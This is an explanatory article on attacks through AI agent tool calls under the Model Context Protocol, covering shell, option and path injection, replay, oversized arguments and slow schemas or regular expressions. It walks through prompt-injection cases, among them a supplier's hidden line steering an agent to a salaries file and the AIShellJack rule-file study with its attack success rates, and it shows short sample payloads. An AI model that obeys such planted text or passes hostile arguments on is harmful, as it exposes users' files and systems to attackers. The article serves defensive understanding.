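# Injection and replay attacks through AI agent tool calls: what screening at a gateway can and cannot stop

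## What happens between an agent's choice of a tool and the tool running?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can answer questions and also take actions, such as reading files, querying a database or sending email. The model produces only text, so to act it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives the values the tool should use. These values are called arguments, or parameters in some documentation. Other software then carries out the request.

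Two long-known kinds of attack reach agents through these calls. In an injection attack, someone gets text into an argument that the receiving software will treat as a command, or as a path to a file it shouldn't open. In a replay attack, someone submits a valid call a second time, for example to make a payment go out twice. An argument can also be too large for the software that receives it. An organisation can place a gateway between its agents and their tools, which is a program that can inspect, refuse, limit and log calls. Gateways stop some of these attacks but miss others, for reasons that are easier to see after following a single call from start to finish.

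### From the model's text to a message

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the March report, a text file on a company server, and the agent has a tool named `read_file`. The tool is a real one, part of an official example server for files. Glama's *read_file*, an entry in a public directory of tool servers, lists one required argument, `path`, and two optional ones that limit the reply to the first or last lines. (The maintainers now recommend `read_text_file` instead, but the older name is easier to follow.)

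The agent and server communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents find and call tools on separate servers. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, developers could build against one standard instead of maintaining a separate connector for each data source. MCP's main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the post announcing the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

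Before the model can choose a tool, the agent framework (the software wrapped around the model) requests a list of tools from each connected server. The list gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally states the arguments the tool takes. The framework passes all this to the model as text. When the user asks for the summary, the model writes a short block. In the format set out in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the block has an `id`, the `name` of the tool and an `input` object, here holding the path `/srv/reports/march.txt`. No file has been touched yet. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself; the developer's code or Anthropic's servers carry out its request.

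The framework reads the block, works out which server offers `read_file` and writes a message for that server. This is the last point at which a person can easily step in. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that applications show the user the arguments before sending them and let a person refuse the call. When an agent works unattended, nobody is there to read the arguments.

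### The message, part by part

MCP messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a format that the JSON-RPC Working Group (2010) defined so that one program can ask another to run a named procedure. JSON is a plain-text notation for structured data. For the March report, the message looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_file",
    "arguments": {
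      "path": "/srv/reports/march.txt"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "report-agent",
        "version": "2.3"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

| Part | What it holds | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| `jsonrpc` | Version of the message format, always "2.0" | Framework |
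| `id` | A label for matching the response to the request | Framework |
| `method` | The operation; `tools/call` runs a tool | Framework |
| `name` | The tool | Model |
| `arguments` | The values for the tool, here one path | Model |
| `_meta` | Protocol version, the client's name, and the optional features it supports | Framework |

The model supplies only the tool's name and its arguments. If an argument is a path, the framework encodes it so that a quotation mark or bracket inside it stays part of the path and can't alter the neighbouring fields. A hostile argument therefore normally arrives in a well-formed message. Any harm comes later, when another component acts on the path.

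The `id` doesn't identify the action the user wanted, so a gateway needs another way to recognise repeated actions. The Model Context Protocol specification forbids a sender to reuse an `id` only while the earlier request has no response yet, so the same client can use it again later. A different client can use the same `id` at the same time. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, a client that loses a response when a connection breaks must send the call again under a new `id`.

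The client's name in `_meta` does not prove where a call came from either. The sender writes it, the protocol does not verify it, and the specification advises against relying on it for security decisions. A server that has to establish who is calling uses credentials, which on a remote connection typically travel in the web request's headers, outside the JSON.

### Through the gateway to the file system

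Where the message goes next depends on where the tool server runs. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes two transports. A server on the same machine as the agent can exchange messages with it over standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. A remote server receives each message as a web request, through a transport called Streamable HTTP. Local messages never pass through a gateway on the network, so an operator who wants to screen them has to intercept them on the machine itself. The official file server commonly runs locally, so the example requires the assumption that the company has put a version of it on the network.

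On that assumption, the gateway receives the whole request. It can check whether this agent may use `read_file`, count the agent's recent calls, compare the path with a list of dangerous patterns and write a log entry. Then it forwards or refuses the request. The simpler checks don't require parsing the JSON, because Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) now specifies that HTTP headers repeat the method and the tool's name.

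The software developer Simon Willison (2026) argues in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest* that MCP tools are easier to audit and control than a terminal with internet access, which he considers risky to give an agent. He is surely right about a call like this one, because `read_file` has one path in one labelled field, whereas a terminal command mixes program, options and data in a single line. But the gateway holds only the text of the path and doesn't open the file.

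The tool server receives the call and checks the arguments against the schema. For a path, this check can establish little more than that the value is text. The server then applies its own rules. An administrator starting the official file server can give it a list of allowed directories, as Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server* explains, and the server validates the path before reading. If the path passes, the server calls the operating system to open it, and the file system resolves the text into a location on disk and returns what is stored there.

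The file system is an interpreter here, meaning a component that gives text an effect. Command shells and database engines are also interpreters. Until the file system acts on it, `/srv/reports/march.txt` is a string that one program passes to the next. The file system turns that string into access to a file, using its own rules about what each character means.

The tool server then returns the file's contents in a response with the `id` 7, the client matches the response to its request, and the framework adds the text to the model's conversation. If the file doesn't exist, the server can report a tool execution error in much the same way, and the specification recommends giving such errors to the model so that it can correct the argument and write a new call. Using the output of one call to choose the next helps the model recover from mistakes, but it also makes a stranger's text dangerous,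 because text in the output can influence what the model does next.

### The revision of 28 July 2026

Until July 2026, a remote call like this one could require a preliminary exchange. In the previous version of MCP, dated 25 November 2025, the client sent an `initialize` request stating its version and capabilities. The server answered with a session identifier, which the client attached to every later request. The May announcement of the release candidate shows the old form, with two requests, alongside the new form, with one (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The final version of 28 July removed both the opening exchange and the protocol session. Willison calls this the most significant change to the specification since its launch.

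Each request now carries its own protocol version and capabilities in `_meta`. The server must process it without inferring anything from earlier requests, even those on the same connection. This change was meant to improve reliability and scalability. A company that runs ten copies of a tool server can send each request to whichever copy is free, with no shared store of sessions. Clients still have to work with servers on older versions, so for now a gateway may receive requests in both formats.

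Applications can keep state between calls. In the specification's example, a shopping tool creates a basket and returns an identifier for it, and the model passes that identifier back as an argument when it adds an item. Developers might earlier have tied the basket to the session. With the identifier passed as an argument, anyone who can influence arguments can try to change the identifier. The specification therefore advises servers with authentication to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use that basket.

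Before the revision, a copied request with a valid session identifier could already work a second time while the session lasted, because the identifier tied the request to a client but did not mark it as used. The revision removed a convenient place to keep a record of past calls. Two copies of one message can now reach two instances of the tool server, and neither instance can tell what the other has processed unless the operator adds a shared store.

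The revision also means that the same call can legitimately arrive twice. When a call requires input from the user partway through, such as confirmation before deleting files, the server now returns a response indicating that input is required. The client collects the user's answer and sends the original call again, with the answer attached and a new `id`. The tool and the arguments are the same both times.

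### Who can influence an argument

The user's request led the model to write `/srv/reports/march.txt`. Other people can have a hand in what it writes, or in what arrives.

Anyone who writes something an agent reads can influence its tool calls. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's March report, and the supplier has added a line near the end asking the reader to open `/srv/reports/salaries.txt` and include the figures in the summary. The framework adds that line to the same stream of text as the user's request. A language model can't reliably distinguish text it should follow from text it should only summarise, so it may write a second `read_file` call with the supplier's path in it. In this attack, called prompt injection, instructions hidden in content an agent reads lead it to act for an attacker. The supplier needs no password or network access. The model may ignore the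 line, but if it follows it, the gateway receives a well-formed call from the right agent, with the right credentials, for a file in a folder the agent is allowed to use.

The operator of a tool server also writes text that the model reads. The framework combines the tools of all connected servers into one list, so a weather tool's description appears alongside the description of `read_file` and can contain instructions about that tool. Each result the server returns can also contain instructions. The MCP specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations (optional notes on its behaviour) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and recommends validating results before passing them to the model. The operator also receives the arguments of every call to its tools that the gateway lets through, and can do whatever it likes with them.

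An attacker may also control a proxy, a load balancer or a stretch of network between the agent and the tool server. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or altering the traffic, but it often ends at an intermediary such as a proxy, which then handles the message unencrypted. An attacker there can replace a path in the tool call after the model has written it, without prompt injection, or store the message unchanged and send it again later. A gateway is also such an intermediary, so anyone who takes it over can do both.

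### What a call does, and how often

Swapping the path (injection) changes what a call does, while resending the message (replay) repeats a valid call, so the two attacks need different defences.

If an attacker changes the item in the shopping tool's call to add to the basket, the wrong item ends up in the basket. Someone who inspected that call and knew what the user wanted could in principle spot the error. If the attacker instead resends the user's own call, the basket holds two of the right item. The second message can be identical to the first, so inspecting it alone doesn't reveal the replay. To detect it, the receiver needs a record of earlier messages or a mark in the message that expires. Neither protects against a hostile argument in a new message.

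How much a replay matters depends on the tool. A repeated payment moves money again, while a repeated `read_file` call leaves the disk unchanged but may give whoever resends it the file's current contents.

Prompt injection can produce an outcome that looks like a replay. For example, hidden text on a web page can lead an agent to place an order it has already placed. Because the agent writes a new request with a new `id`, a defence that looks for copies of old messages may well treat the order as new. An attacker on the path can also combine injection and replay by recording a call that prompt injection produced and sending it again.

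## How does text in an argument become a command or reach a forbidden file?

Many tool servers add the caller's argument to text that the developer wrote, such as the start of a command or the name of a folder, and pass the combined string to an interpreter. Nothing in that string marks which part came from the developer and which from the caller. If the argument contains characters with a special meaning for the interpreter, they take effect as though the developer had typed them.

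JSON encoding doesn't prevent this, because the server decodes the value before using it. A semicolon is still a semicolon after decoding, and a schema that requires only text accepts it.

### Turning one command into two

Suppose a developer writes a tool named `count_lines`, which reports how many lines a file has. Linux already has a program for this, `wc`, and the developer decides to reuse it. The tool server works in the folder `/srv/docs`, takes an argument `name` and joins it to a fixed piece of text:

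```
command = "wc -l " + name
```

The tool server then gives the resulting text to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. If the argument is `march.txt`, the shell receives `wc -l march.txt`. The shell splits this text at the spaces, starts the program named by the first word and passes the other two words to it. `wc` prints the number of lines in the file, and the tool server returns that number to the agent.

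Now suppose the argument is `march.txt; date`. The shell receives this:

```
wc -l march.txt; date
```

A semicolon ends one shell command and begins another, so the shell runs `wc` on the file and then runs `date`, which prints the current date and time. The agent gets back the line count and the date, though the developer never wrote code to return the date. `date` is harmless, but the shell would have run any other program named in its place, with all the permissions of the tool server's account. This attack is called shell injection, a form of command injection.

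The semicolon is one of several shell metacharacters. A pipe feeds one program's output to another, and an angle bracket can write output to a file. A space separates arguments, so if a user asks about a report named `march final.txt`, `wc` receives two names and finds neither file. A developer may well first learn of the flaw from an innocent complaint that the tool fails on some file names.

Putting quotation marks around the value may not fix the problem. OSV's *GHSA-gxw4-4fc5-9gr5* (2025), an advisory in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes an example in the Framelink Figma MCP server, which lets coding agents fetch designs from the design program Figma. The server's `get_figma_data` tool takes a `fileKey`, which identifies a design, and builds a web address from it. If the normal web request failed, the server tried again with `curl`, a command-line download program,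 and assembled the `curl` command as a string for the shell.

The developer had put the address in double quotes. Inside double quotes, a shell treats a semicolon as ordinary text but still performs command substitution, running a command embedded in the text and inserting its output. In the advisory's demonstration, the `fileKey` contained an embedded `id` command, which prints details of the current user account, and the shell ran it. The tool returned a "not found" error because no design had that key, so anyone reading only the reply could have taken the call for a simple mistake.

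An attacker doesn't need direct access to the server for this. According to OSV, prompt injection can lead an agent to call the tool with a hostile key. The maintainers fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-53967) in version 0.6.3, partly by starting `curl` without a shell.

The advisory rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10. Three months later, Zero Day Initiative's *Framelink Figma MCP Server fetchWithRetry Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) described a flaw in the same function under another number, CVE-2025-15061, and rated it 9.8. The lower score assumes that the attack is complex and that a user has to take part, and the higher score assumes neither. The lower score seems more appropriate for a server that only the user's own agent can reach.

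### Reading a value as an option

Suppose the developer of `count_lines` rewrites the tool to prevent shell injection. It now starts `wc` directly and passes `-l` and the file name as two separate items. Because no shell interprets the file name, a semicolon in it has no special meaning.

But `wc` also interprets what it receives. Like most command-line programs, it treats an item that begins with a hyphen as an option, a setting that changes what the program does. The developer's `-l`, for example, restricts the output to a line count. If the argument is `--version`, `wc` on a typical Linux system prints its version number without opening any file, and the tool returns that text in place of the count.

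This is option injection, also known as argument injection. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw, lists it as CWE-88. The caller can't choose a different program, so the possible damage depends on which options the permitted program has. The options of `wc` are of little use to an attacker, but other common programs have options that write output to a chosen file, load a different configuration or start a helper program. Some of these options can do as much harm as an injected command. An operator who approves a program for its usual job may therefore also be allowing these other actions.

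A small detail of a tool's code can determine whether it has this flaw, even when the argument in the tool call is the same. If the developer had passed the full path, `wc` would have received `/srv/docs/--version` and, because that begins with a slash, would have looked for a file with that name.

### Leaving the folder

Path traversal works without a shell or options. For example, a tool that should serve only the files in `/srv/docs` might accept a path relative to that folder and join the two, so the argument `march.txt` becomes `/srv/docs/march.txt`.

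In a path, two dots stand for the folder one level up. If the argument is `../payroll.txt`, the tool server requests `/srv/docs/../payroll.txt` from the operating system. Working from left to right, the operating system enters `srv`, enters `docs`, goes back up to `srv` and opens the `payroll.txt` there, which is outside `/srv/docs`. It allows this because programs often use `..` to refer to neighbouring folders, and the request doesn't indicate that the tool's developer meant this path to stay inside `/srv/docs`.

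Most developers who think about this add a check, and a tempting one is to test whether the path begins with the text `/srv/docs`. Every path in this table passes that test:

| Path | Where it leads | Inside the folder? |
|---|---|---|
| `/srv/docs/march.txt` | `/srv/docs/march.txt` | Yes |
| `/srv/docs/../payroll.txt` | `/srv/payroll.txt` | No |
| `/srv/docs-private/plan.txt` | `/srv/docs-private/plan.txt` | No |
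| `/srv/docs/latest.txt`, a link to `/srv/payroll.txt` | `/srv/payroll.txt` | No |

The server can catch the path with `..` by resolving it, which means working out the location it leads to, and then testing the result. Resolving doesn't help with `/srv/docs-private/plan.txt`, because that path is already in its final form and leads to a different folder whose name also starts with `docs`. To exclude it, the server has to compare whole folder names, so that `docs` doesn't match `docs-private`.

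The official file server, which provides the `read_file` tool, contained this error. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), the server could give access to unintended files if their paths began with the same text as an allowed directory. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported the flaw, and the maintainers fixed it in version 2025.7.1. GitLab rates it critical, at 9.6 out of 10. That may overstate the danger for many users, since an attacker gains access only to neighbouring folders whose names begin with the allowed folder's name. But such folders, like a `docs-old` or `docs-backup` next to `docs`, aren't rare.

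The last path in the table involves a symbolic link, a file-system entry that contains the path of another file or folder. When a program opens the link, the operating system opens the target instead. The link's own path has no `..` in it and lies inside the folder, so it passes a check on the text even if the target is outside. Beber found that the official file server had this problem too. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes access to unintended files through links inside allowed directories. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) classes the flaw as CWE-59 (link following), while the prefix error comes under CWE-22 (path traversal). The two databases list different older 0.6 releases as containing the fix, but both recommend version 2025.7.1.

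Someone has to create the link before an attacker can use it. An administrator may have done so for convenience, or the attacker may have access to another tool that can create links.

Checking whether a path stays inside a folder therefore requires access to the disk. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, used a strict version of this check when they searched tool servers for flaws. Their software records each path a tool tries to open, follows any links to find the real locations of that path and the permitted folder, and checks whether the file is inside the folder.

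Even this test doesn't block access to a file that the agent is allowed to read but the user didn't ask for, such as the salaries file requested in the supplier's hidden text.

### Spreading the attack over two calls

An attacker's text can take effect after the call that carries it. One tool can save the text to a file, which may be its normal job, and another can later run the file.

In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for combinations like this among tools on the same server. Their system, SCAN-MCP, uses language models to read each tool's source code and note where outside text enters and where it could do harm. It then looks for chains that lead from one tool to another through a shared file, a database record or something similar. It reported 20 chains in a sample of 100 servers. The researchers reproduced 19 of them, on nine servers, by hand in an isolated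 environment.

None of the 19 attacks worked when only the last tool in each chain was called, starting from the same clean state. So the earlier calls were necessary, at least under the conditions tested, and a developer who reviewed only the last tool could easily have considered it safe.

### How common the flaws are

Estimates of how many tool servers have these flaws vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. The study by Ananto and colleagues is probably the best guide to ordinary open-source servers, because they ran the software and checked the results by hand.

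The researchers started with a catalogue of 13,875 MCP records and kept projects that had at least ten GitHub stars and were written in Python or JavaScript. Many of these failed to install or needed an account with an outside service. They ended up with 273 servers on which at least one tool call succeeded. They tested the tools by fuzzing, which means calling a program automatically with large numbers of unusual or hostile values. Their system chose values to suit each tool's description, so an argument described as a file path received attempts at path traversal. They fuzzed most tools for 60 seconds each.

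The system flagged 508 possible flaws. The researchers removed 103 that were not real vulnerabilities and 152 duplicates, which left 253 flaws in 118 of the 273 servers (43%). Only about a quarter of these flaws are of the kinds explained above, with 64 cases of path traversal and three of operating-system command injection. Another 115 are reflected output, in which a tool returns hostile text without making it safe to display, and 58 are log injection, in which hostile text ends up in a log and can pass for genuine entries. The 43% is therefore not the share of servers that an attacker could take over.

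The tests had real effects on the researchers' own machine. One server deleted files outside its workspace, and another followed a generated path out of its permitted folder.

The count probably misses many flaws as well. The fuzzer couldn't examine code behind a login it didn't have, and some servers rejected every value before their main code ran. Ananto and colleagues also tried five other methods on the same 273 servers, and each flagged between 46 and 119 of them. Some of the disagreement is over what counts as a flaw. Some tools are meant to run code the caller supplies, and a rival scanner, VIPER-MCP, confirmed attacks on four of these that Ananto and colleagues' system didn't report. Ananto and colleagues don't consider these flaws, because the tools are working as intended. That seems right for counting programming errors, but it leaves out some of the most dangerous tools an agent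 can have.

For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched the public internet for MCP servers in July 2026, confirmed 640 and actively tested 414. The tests found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, including path traversal and SQL injection, in which hostile text changes a database query. In several cases the hostile path was in the cursor, a value a client sends to request the next page of a long list, rather than in a tool's arguments.

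Across the 640 servers, Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run shell commands without any access controls. An attacker who finds one doesn't need an injection flaw, or even an agent. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* explains that an MCP server is a web API (an interface through which programs send requests to a service) and accepts requests from any client that can send them. Padilla sampled only servers exposed to the internet, so the counts can't show how common such flaws are in servers that run on a developer's own computer.

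The largest count comes from Zha and colleagues, who ran SCAN-MCP on the source code of 10,121 servers collected between April and July 2025. It produced 27,123 reports, including 8,669 of injection and 9,111 of broken access control, a category that includes overly broad access to files. Most of the reports are unconfirmed, and the researchers warn against reading the totals as a measure of prevalence. In a sample of 100 servers, they reproduced 124 of 150 reports (83%) by hand. Semgrep, a widely used scanner that searches code for known patterns, produced 141 reports on the same sample, of which only 27 (19%) were confirmed. A count based on unchecked scanner reports could therefore be several times too high.

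There is much weaker support for the older claims that 43% of MCP servers allow command injection and that 22% leak files from outside their intended folders. Both figures appear in Equixly's *MCP Servers* (2025), a security company's blog post from March. Equixly tested some of the most popular servers over about a month, but the post doesn't give the number tested or explain the method.

Equixly's percentages look more like a breakdown of the flaws it found, although its post presents them as shares of the server implementations it tested. The post lists 43% for command injection, 30% for unrestricted fetching of web addresses, 22% for file access and 5% for everything else. These add up to exactly 100%, which would be unlikely for shares of servers, since a server can have more than one flaw and some presumably have none.

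Four months later, Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (2025) repeated the 22% and credited it to an unnamed academic study. The figure more likely came from Equixly's post. Docker may have taken it from another article, because its figure for web fetching is 33%, not Equixly's 30%. Neither the 43% nor the 22% is a sound basis for estimating how many servers are vulnerable now.

### From hidden text to a running command

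A flaw in a tool server matters most if an outsider can get hostile text into its arguments. With prompt injection, that depends on whether the model follows the instructions in the text it reads. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happened in AI coding editors, where an agent writes code and runs terminal commands. The whole argument is a command in these editors, so an attacker who can get the model to write a harmful one doesn't need a semicolon or a badly written tool.

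Developers who use these editors often download rule files, text files that tell the agent what coding conventions to follow. Liu and colleagues built a test system, AIShellJack, that inserted one hostile instruction into a rule file. They prepared 314 instructions from a public collection of security tests, covering 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack methods. Most described an action in everyday language and left the model to work out the command. Each presented the action as a debugging step to complete before any other work. AIShellJack then opened a software project and gave the editor a routine request to reorganise the code according to the rules.

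The researchers tested two editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in versions from mid-2025. They ran each test once and let the editors execute commands without asking for approval. When Cursor chose the model automatically, the attack succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project. Instructions to gather information about the machine succeeded more often (91% on average) than instructions to send data out (56%).

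The researchers also compared editors and models on one of the projects. Attack success rates ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 83.4% for Cursor on its automatic setting. Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 69.1% of the attacks in Cursor but 52.2% in Copilot, so the software around the model seems to make a difference too.

AIShellJack judged success by comparing the commands that ran with the expected ones, and it could count a partial match, so a success didn't always mean a completed attack. Two of the researchers reviewed 339 results by hand. They agreed with its classification in 99.1% of cases and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had fully carried out the intended action.

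The wording of the hostile instruction strongly affected whether an attack succeeded. In a smaller test with 20 instructions, Liu and colleagues changed the user's request in several ways, and at least 15 of the 20 attacks still succeeded each time. But when they removed parts of the framing around the instruction, one version succeeded once and another never did. So the models weren't executing everything they read. The high success rates came from a framing that happened to work, though an attacker can keep trying different framings until one does.

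Requiring approval for terminal commands would have stopped some of these attacks, but not necessarily all. In a variation on the test, 277 of 314 cases ended with the hostile action in the project's source code, where it could run the next time the developer started the program.

All these rates describe 2025 models with approval switched off, and current models may have quite different rates. In October 2026, Ananto and colleagues found a more basic weakness that doesn't depend on the model choosing a harmful action. When they asked a model to repeat text that had the form of a tool call, the agent framework treated the repeated text as a real call and ran the tool with the arguments in it. They reproduced this in six frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI. It is safest for tool developers to assume that an attacker may have written any argument, even one that comes from a trusted agent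 and fits the schema.

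## What can an oversized argument do?

A very large argument can do harm whatever it contains, because every program that handles it uses memory, time or storage. It can exhaust those resources on the tool server, or on the gateway that inspects and logs the call. If the argument is longer than the part of a message that a security filter reads, the filter also lets through text it never examined.

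A model is unlikely to write an oversized argument. A megabyte of English is roughly a quarter of a million tokens, the word fragments a language model generates, so writing that much would be slow and expensive. More often, the text comes from ordinary software. An agent framework may copy a file into a call, or an attacker's program may send requests directly to a server that accepts them from any client.

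### Exhausting the tool server

A tool server typically reads the whole message into memory, decodes the JSON and passes the values to the tool. If it holds three copies of a 10 MB argument, one call takes 30 MB and 50 simultaneous calls take 1.5 GB. On a small machine, the operating system may then stop the process, and every agent that uses the server loses access to the server's tools.

Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for software that screens MCP traffic, limits the arguments of a call to 1,048,576 bytes (1 MiB) to prevent attacks that use up memory. But the limit belongs to the trust-gated server, a component that runs a tool only for callers with a high enough trust score and the right permissions. The gateway itself checks the tool against a deny list and an allow list, asks for approval if the tool is sensitive, and applies a rate limit. None of these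 checks limits argument size, so an operator who puts the gateway in front of ordinary tool servers has to add a size limit.

The trust-gated server checks size before its other checks, but this may still be late because it measures the arguments as JSON text, normally after receiving and decoding the message. A receiver can protect itself earlier by counting bytes as they arrive and closing the connection at the limit.

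### Filling the gateway's log

Under Microsoft's specification, the gateway records every decision in an audit log, along with the arguments of the call. Suppose each agent makes 100 calls in five minutes, the most that the default rate limit allows, and each call carries 1 MiB of arguments:

| Agents | Period | Calls | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 100 | 100 MiB |
| 100 | 5 minutes | 10,000 | 9.8 GiB |
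| 100 | 1 day | 2,880,000 | 2.7 TiB |

Every agent here stays within the rate and size limits, but if the log keeps arguments in full, the operator has to store all the argument data the agents send.

The total can go even higher because the gateway also logs the calls it refuses, so an agent that has used up its allowance can keep adding to the log. The gateway doesn't check size, so it may also log a 5 MiB argument in full before the trust-gated server rejects it. If the operator forwards log entries to a monitoring system, there are two copies of each. Under the specification, components are supposed to deny calls when something goes wrong, so a full disk could block every agent.

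Limiting the number of entries is less effective when each entry can be large. The trust-gated server keeps a history of 1,000 calls by default, which comes to nearly 1 GiB if each call takes up 1 MiB.

An operator could instead log a large argument's length, its first few hundred characters and a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the whole text. An investigator with a copy of a file could use the hash to confirm that an agent sent it, but couldn't recover the file from the hash. This loses some evidence but seems a good trade for large arguments, since the gateway can still log short ones in full.

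### Reaching past the inspected part

Web application firewalls often inspect only the beginning of each request. Amazon documents this limit for its own firewall, AWS WAF, which checks each request against a set of rules. Customers can place AWS WAF in front of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway, a hosted gateway for agent tools.

By default, AWS WAF can inspect only the first 16 KB of the body of a request to this gateway, which contains the JSON message. A customer can raise the limit to 64 KB. But the gateway accepts tool calls of up to 6 MB by default, according to AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. For a call of that size, AWS WAF inspects about 0.3% of the message at the default setting and about 1% at the highest. If it allows the request, the gateway receives the whole message, including the part that AWS WAF didn't inspect.

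Each rule that inspects the body has a setting for oversized requests:

| Setting | What AWS WAF does when the body is over the limit |
|---|---|
| Continue | Checks the part within the limit |
| Match | Treats the request as matching the rule, without checking it |
| No match | Treats the request as not matching the rule, without checking it |

In the AWS console, the customer has to choose one of these. A rule created another way, such as through a script, defaults to Continue.

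The Continue option gives little protection against a deliberate attack, because the firewall inspects only the first 16 KB and the sender can put the malicious text after that. The tool server still acts on all of the text. The safe choice is to refuse any request that the firewall can't inspect in full, by choosing Match in a rule whose action is to block. AWS suggests a separate rule that blocks every body over the limit, placed ahead of the other rules that inspect bodies. A separate rule is particularly useful with ready-made rule groups, since the customer may not control how those handle oversized requests.

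AWS is stricter when its firewall, AWS WAF, is unreachable or times out. It blocks the call by default and advises customers to change this only when availability matters more than security. The same reasoning applies to a message the firewall has only partly read.

Header inspection is limited too. A rule that inspects all headers together covers at most the first 8 KB or the first 200 headers, whichever comes first, though a rule for a single header can inspect all of it. The limit on inspecting them together matters more since the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which added support for copying selected arguments into headers.

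An oversized argument can also get past a human reviewer. Microsoft's gateway passes the arguments of a sensitive call to an approval function, which may show them to a person. A 1 MiB argument is about as long as two novels, so that person is unlikely to read it closely before clicking "approve".

### Small arguments that take a long time

A limit in bytes doesn't cover every case, because some short inputs take a lot of resources to process. JSON allows lists inside lists, and each level needs only an opening and a closing bracket. `[[[[]]]]` has four levels in eight bytes, so 5,000 levels fit in 10,000 bytes. Many programs process nested data with a function that calls itself once per level. Each unfinished call uses part of the stack, a small area of memory with a fixed size, and enough levels can fill it and crash the program.

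A receiver therefore needs a limit on depth as well as on size. MCP Security Standard's *MCP-INPUT-02 — Input Bounds Enforcement*, a draft that isn't part of the protocol, proposes defaults of 10 levels of nesting, 10 KB per string, 1,000 items per list and 1 MB for the whole message. The overall limit is necessary because a list of 1,000 strings of 10 KB each would meet the other three limits but total 10 MB.

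Checking an argument against a schema can also be slow, and here the danger may come from the tool server, whose operator writes the schema that a client or gateway may use to validate arguments. If a schema contains 21 definitions, each referring twice to the next, a validator that follows every reference afresh checks the last definition 2<sup>20</sup> times, or about a million, even if the argument is a single word. With 31 definitions, it would do so about a billion times, though the schema would still be only a few kilobytes. A validator can avoid this by storing and reusing earlier results.

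Many don't avoid such growth. Attouche, Baazizi and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of Modern JSON Schema*, found that many established validators took exponential time on some schemas for which a much faster method exists. They also proved that one feature of the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, the dynamic reference, makes validation PSPACE-complete. That puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method is fast in every case. (A dynamic reference is one whose target can change depending on which other schema led to it.)

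But the proof also shows that if the schema is fixed and only the argument grows, a good validator's running time grows polynomially, which is far slower than exponentially. An attacker who controls only arguments can therefore slow validation much less than one who writes schemas. *Blaze*, a paper on faster validation, reports that dynamic references are very rare in practice, so a gateway could probably refuse schemas that contain them without much inconvenience.

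The July 2026 revision of MCP made the computing load of validation more relevant by letting tool schemas use any JSON Schema 2020-12 keyword. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) recommends "reasonable bounds" on validation but gives no numbers. Its examples are a maximum schema depth, a cap on the total number of subschemas (schemas nested inside the main one), and a time limit for each validation.

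The revision has a firmer rule for references to schemas elsewhere on the network, which software must not fetch automatically. A developer may offer fetching as an option, but it has to be off by default and should have timeouts and size limits. If an unresolved reference causes validation of the schema to fail, the software should reject the schema rather than accept every argument. ExMCP, a library for building MCP software, already limits schema size, depth, the number of subschemas and validation time. These bounds apply to schemas and their validation, so an operator still has to limit the size of arguments separately.

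### Regular expressions that take exponential time

Gateways often describe dangerous text with regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns. The pattern `a*` means any number of a's, including none, and `(aa*)*` means any number of groups of one or more a's. Both describe the same strings, but the second can be much slower to check.

Suppose a program tests whether the whole string `aaab` matches the pattern `(aa*)*`. It doesn't, because of the `b`. A backtracking engine, which tries one possibility at a time, fails at the last character and then goes back to try other ways of grouping the a's. Three a's can be grouped in four ways: `aaa`, `aa` and `a`, `a` and `aa`, or three single letters. Each additional `a` doubles the number of ways. With 30 a's there are 536,870,912, and the engine may try them all before rejecting the 31-character string.

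*SoK* (Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with `a*a*`, where matching time grows with the square of the input's length. A size limit helps with `a*a*`, since 1,000 characters need about a million steps and 1 MiB needs about a trillion, but it does almost nothing for `(aa*)*`.

The remedy is a different kind of engine, based on a method that Ken Thompson published in 1968. It reads the string once and keeps track of every position in the pattern that could fit the text so far. When two ways of grouping the a's lead to the same position, the engine stores that position only once, so the running time is proportional to the length of the string. Google's RE2 library works this way. Such engines support fewer features. For example, a pattern in RE2 can't require a later part of the text to repeat an earlier part.

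Bhuiyan and colleagues found that many mainstream engines now have some defence against exponential patterns, though it doesn't always make matching run in linear time. They also found that almost no studies had tested whether attackers could exploit slow patterns against real systems. The practical risk is therefore hard to judge, but slow patterns have caused outages without any attacker, at Stack Overflow in 2016 and Cloudflare in 2019. In Cloudflare's case, a slow pattern in a new rule for its own web application firewall took websites offline.

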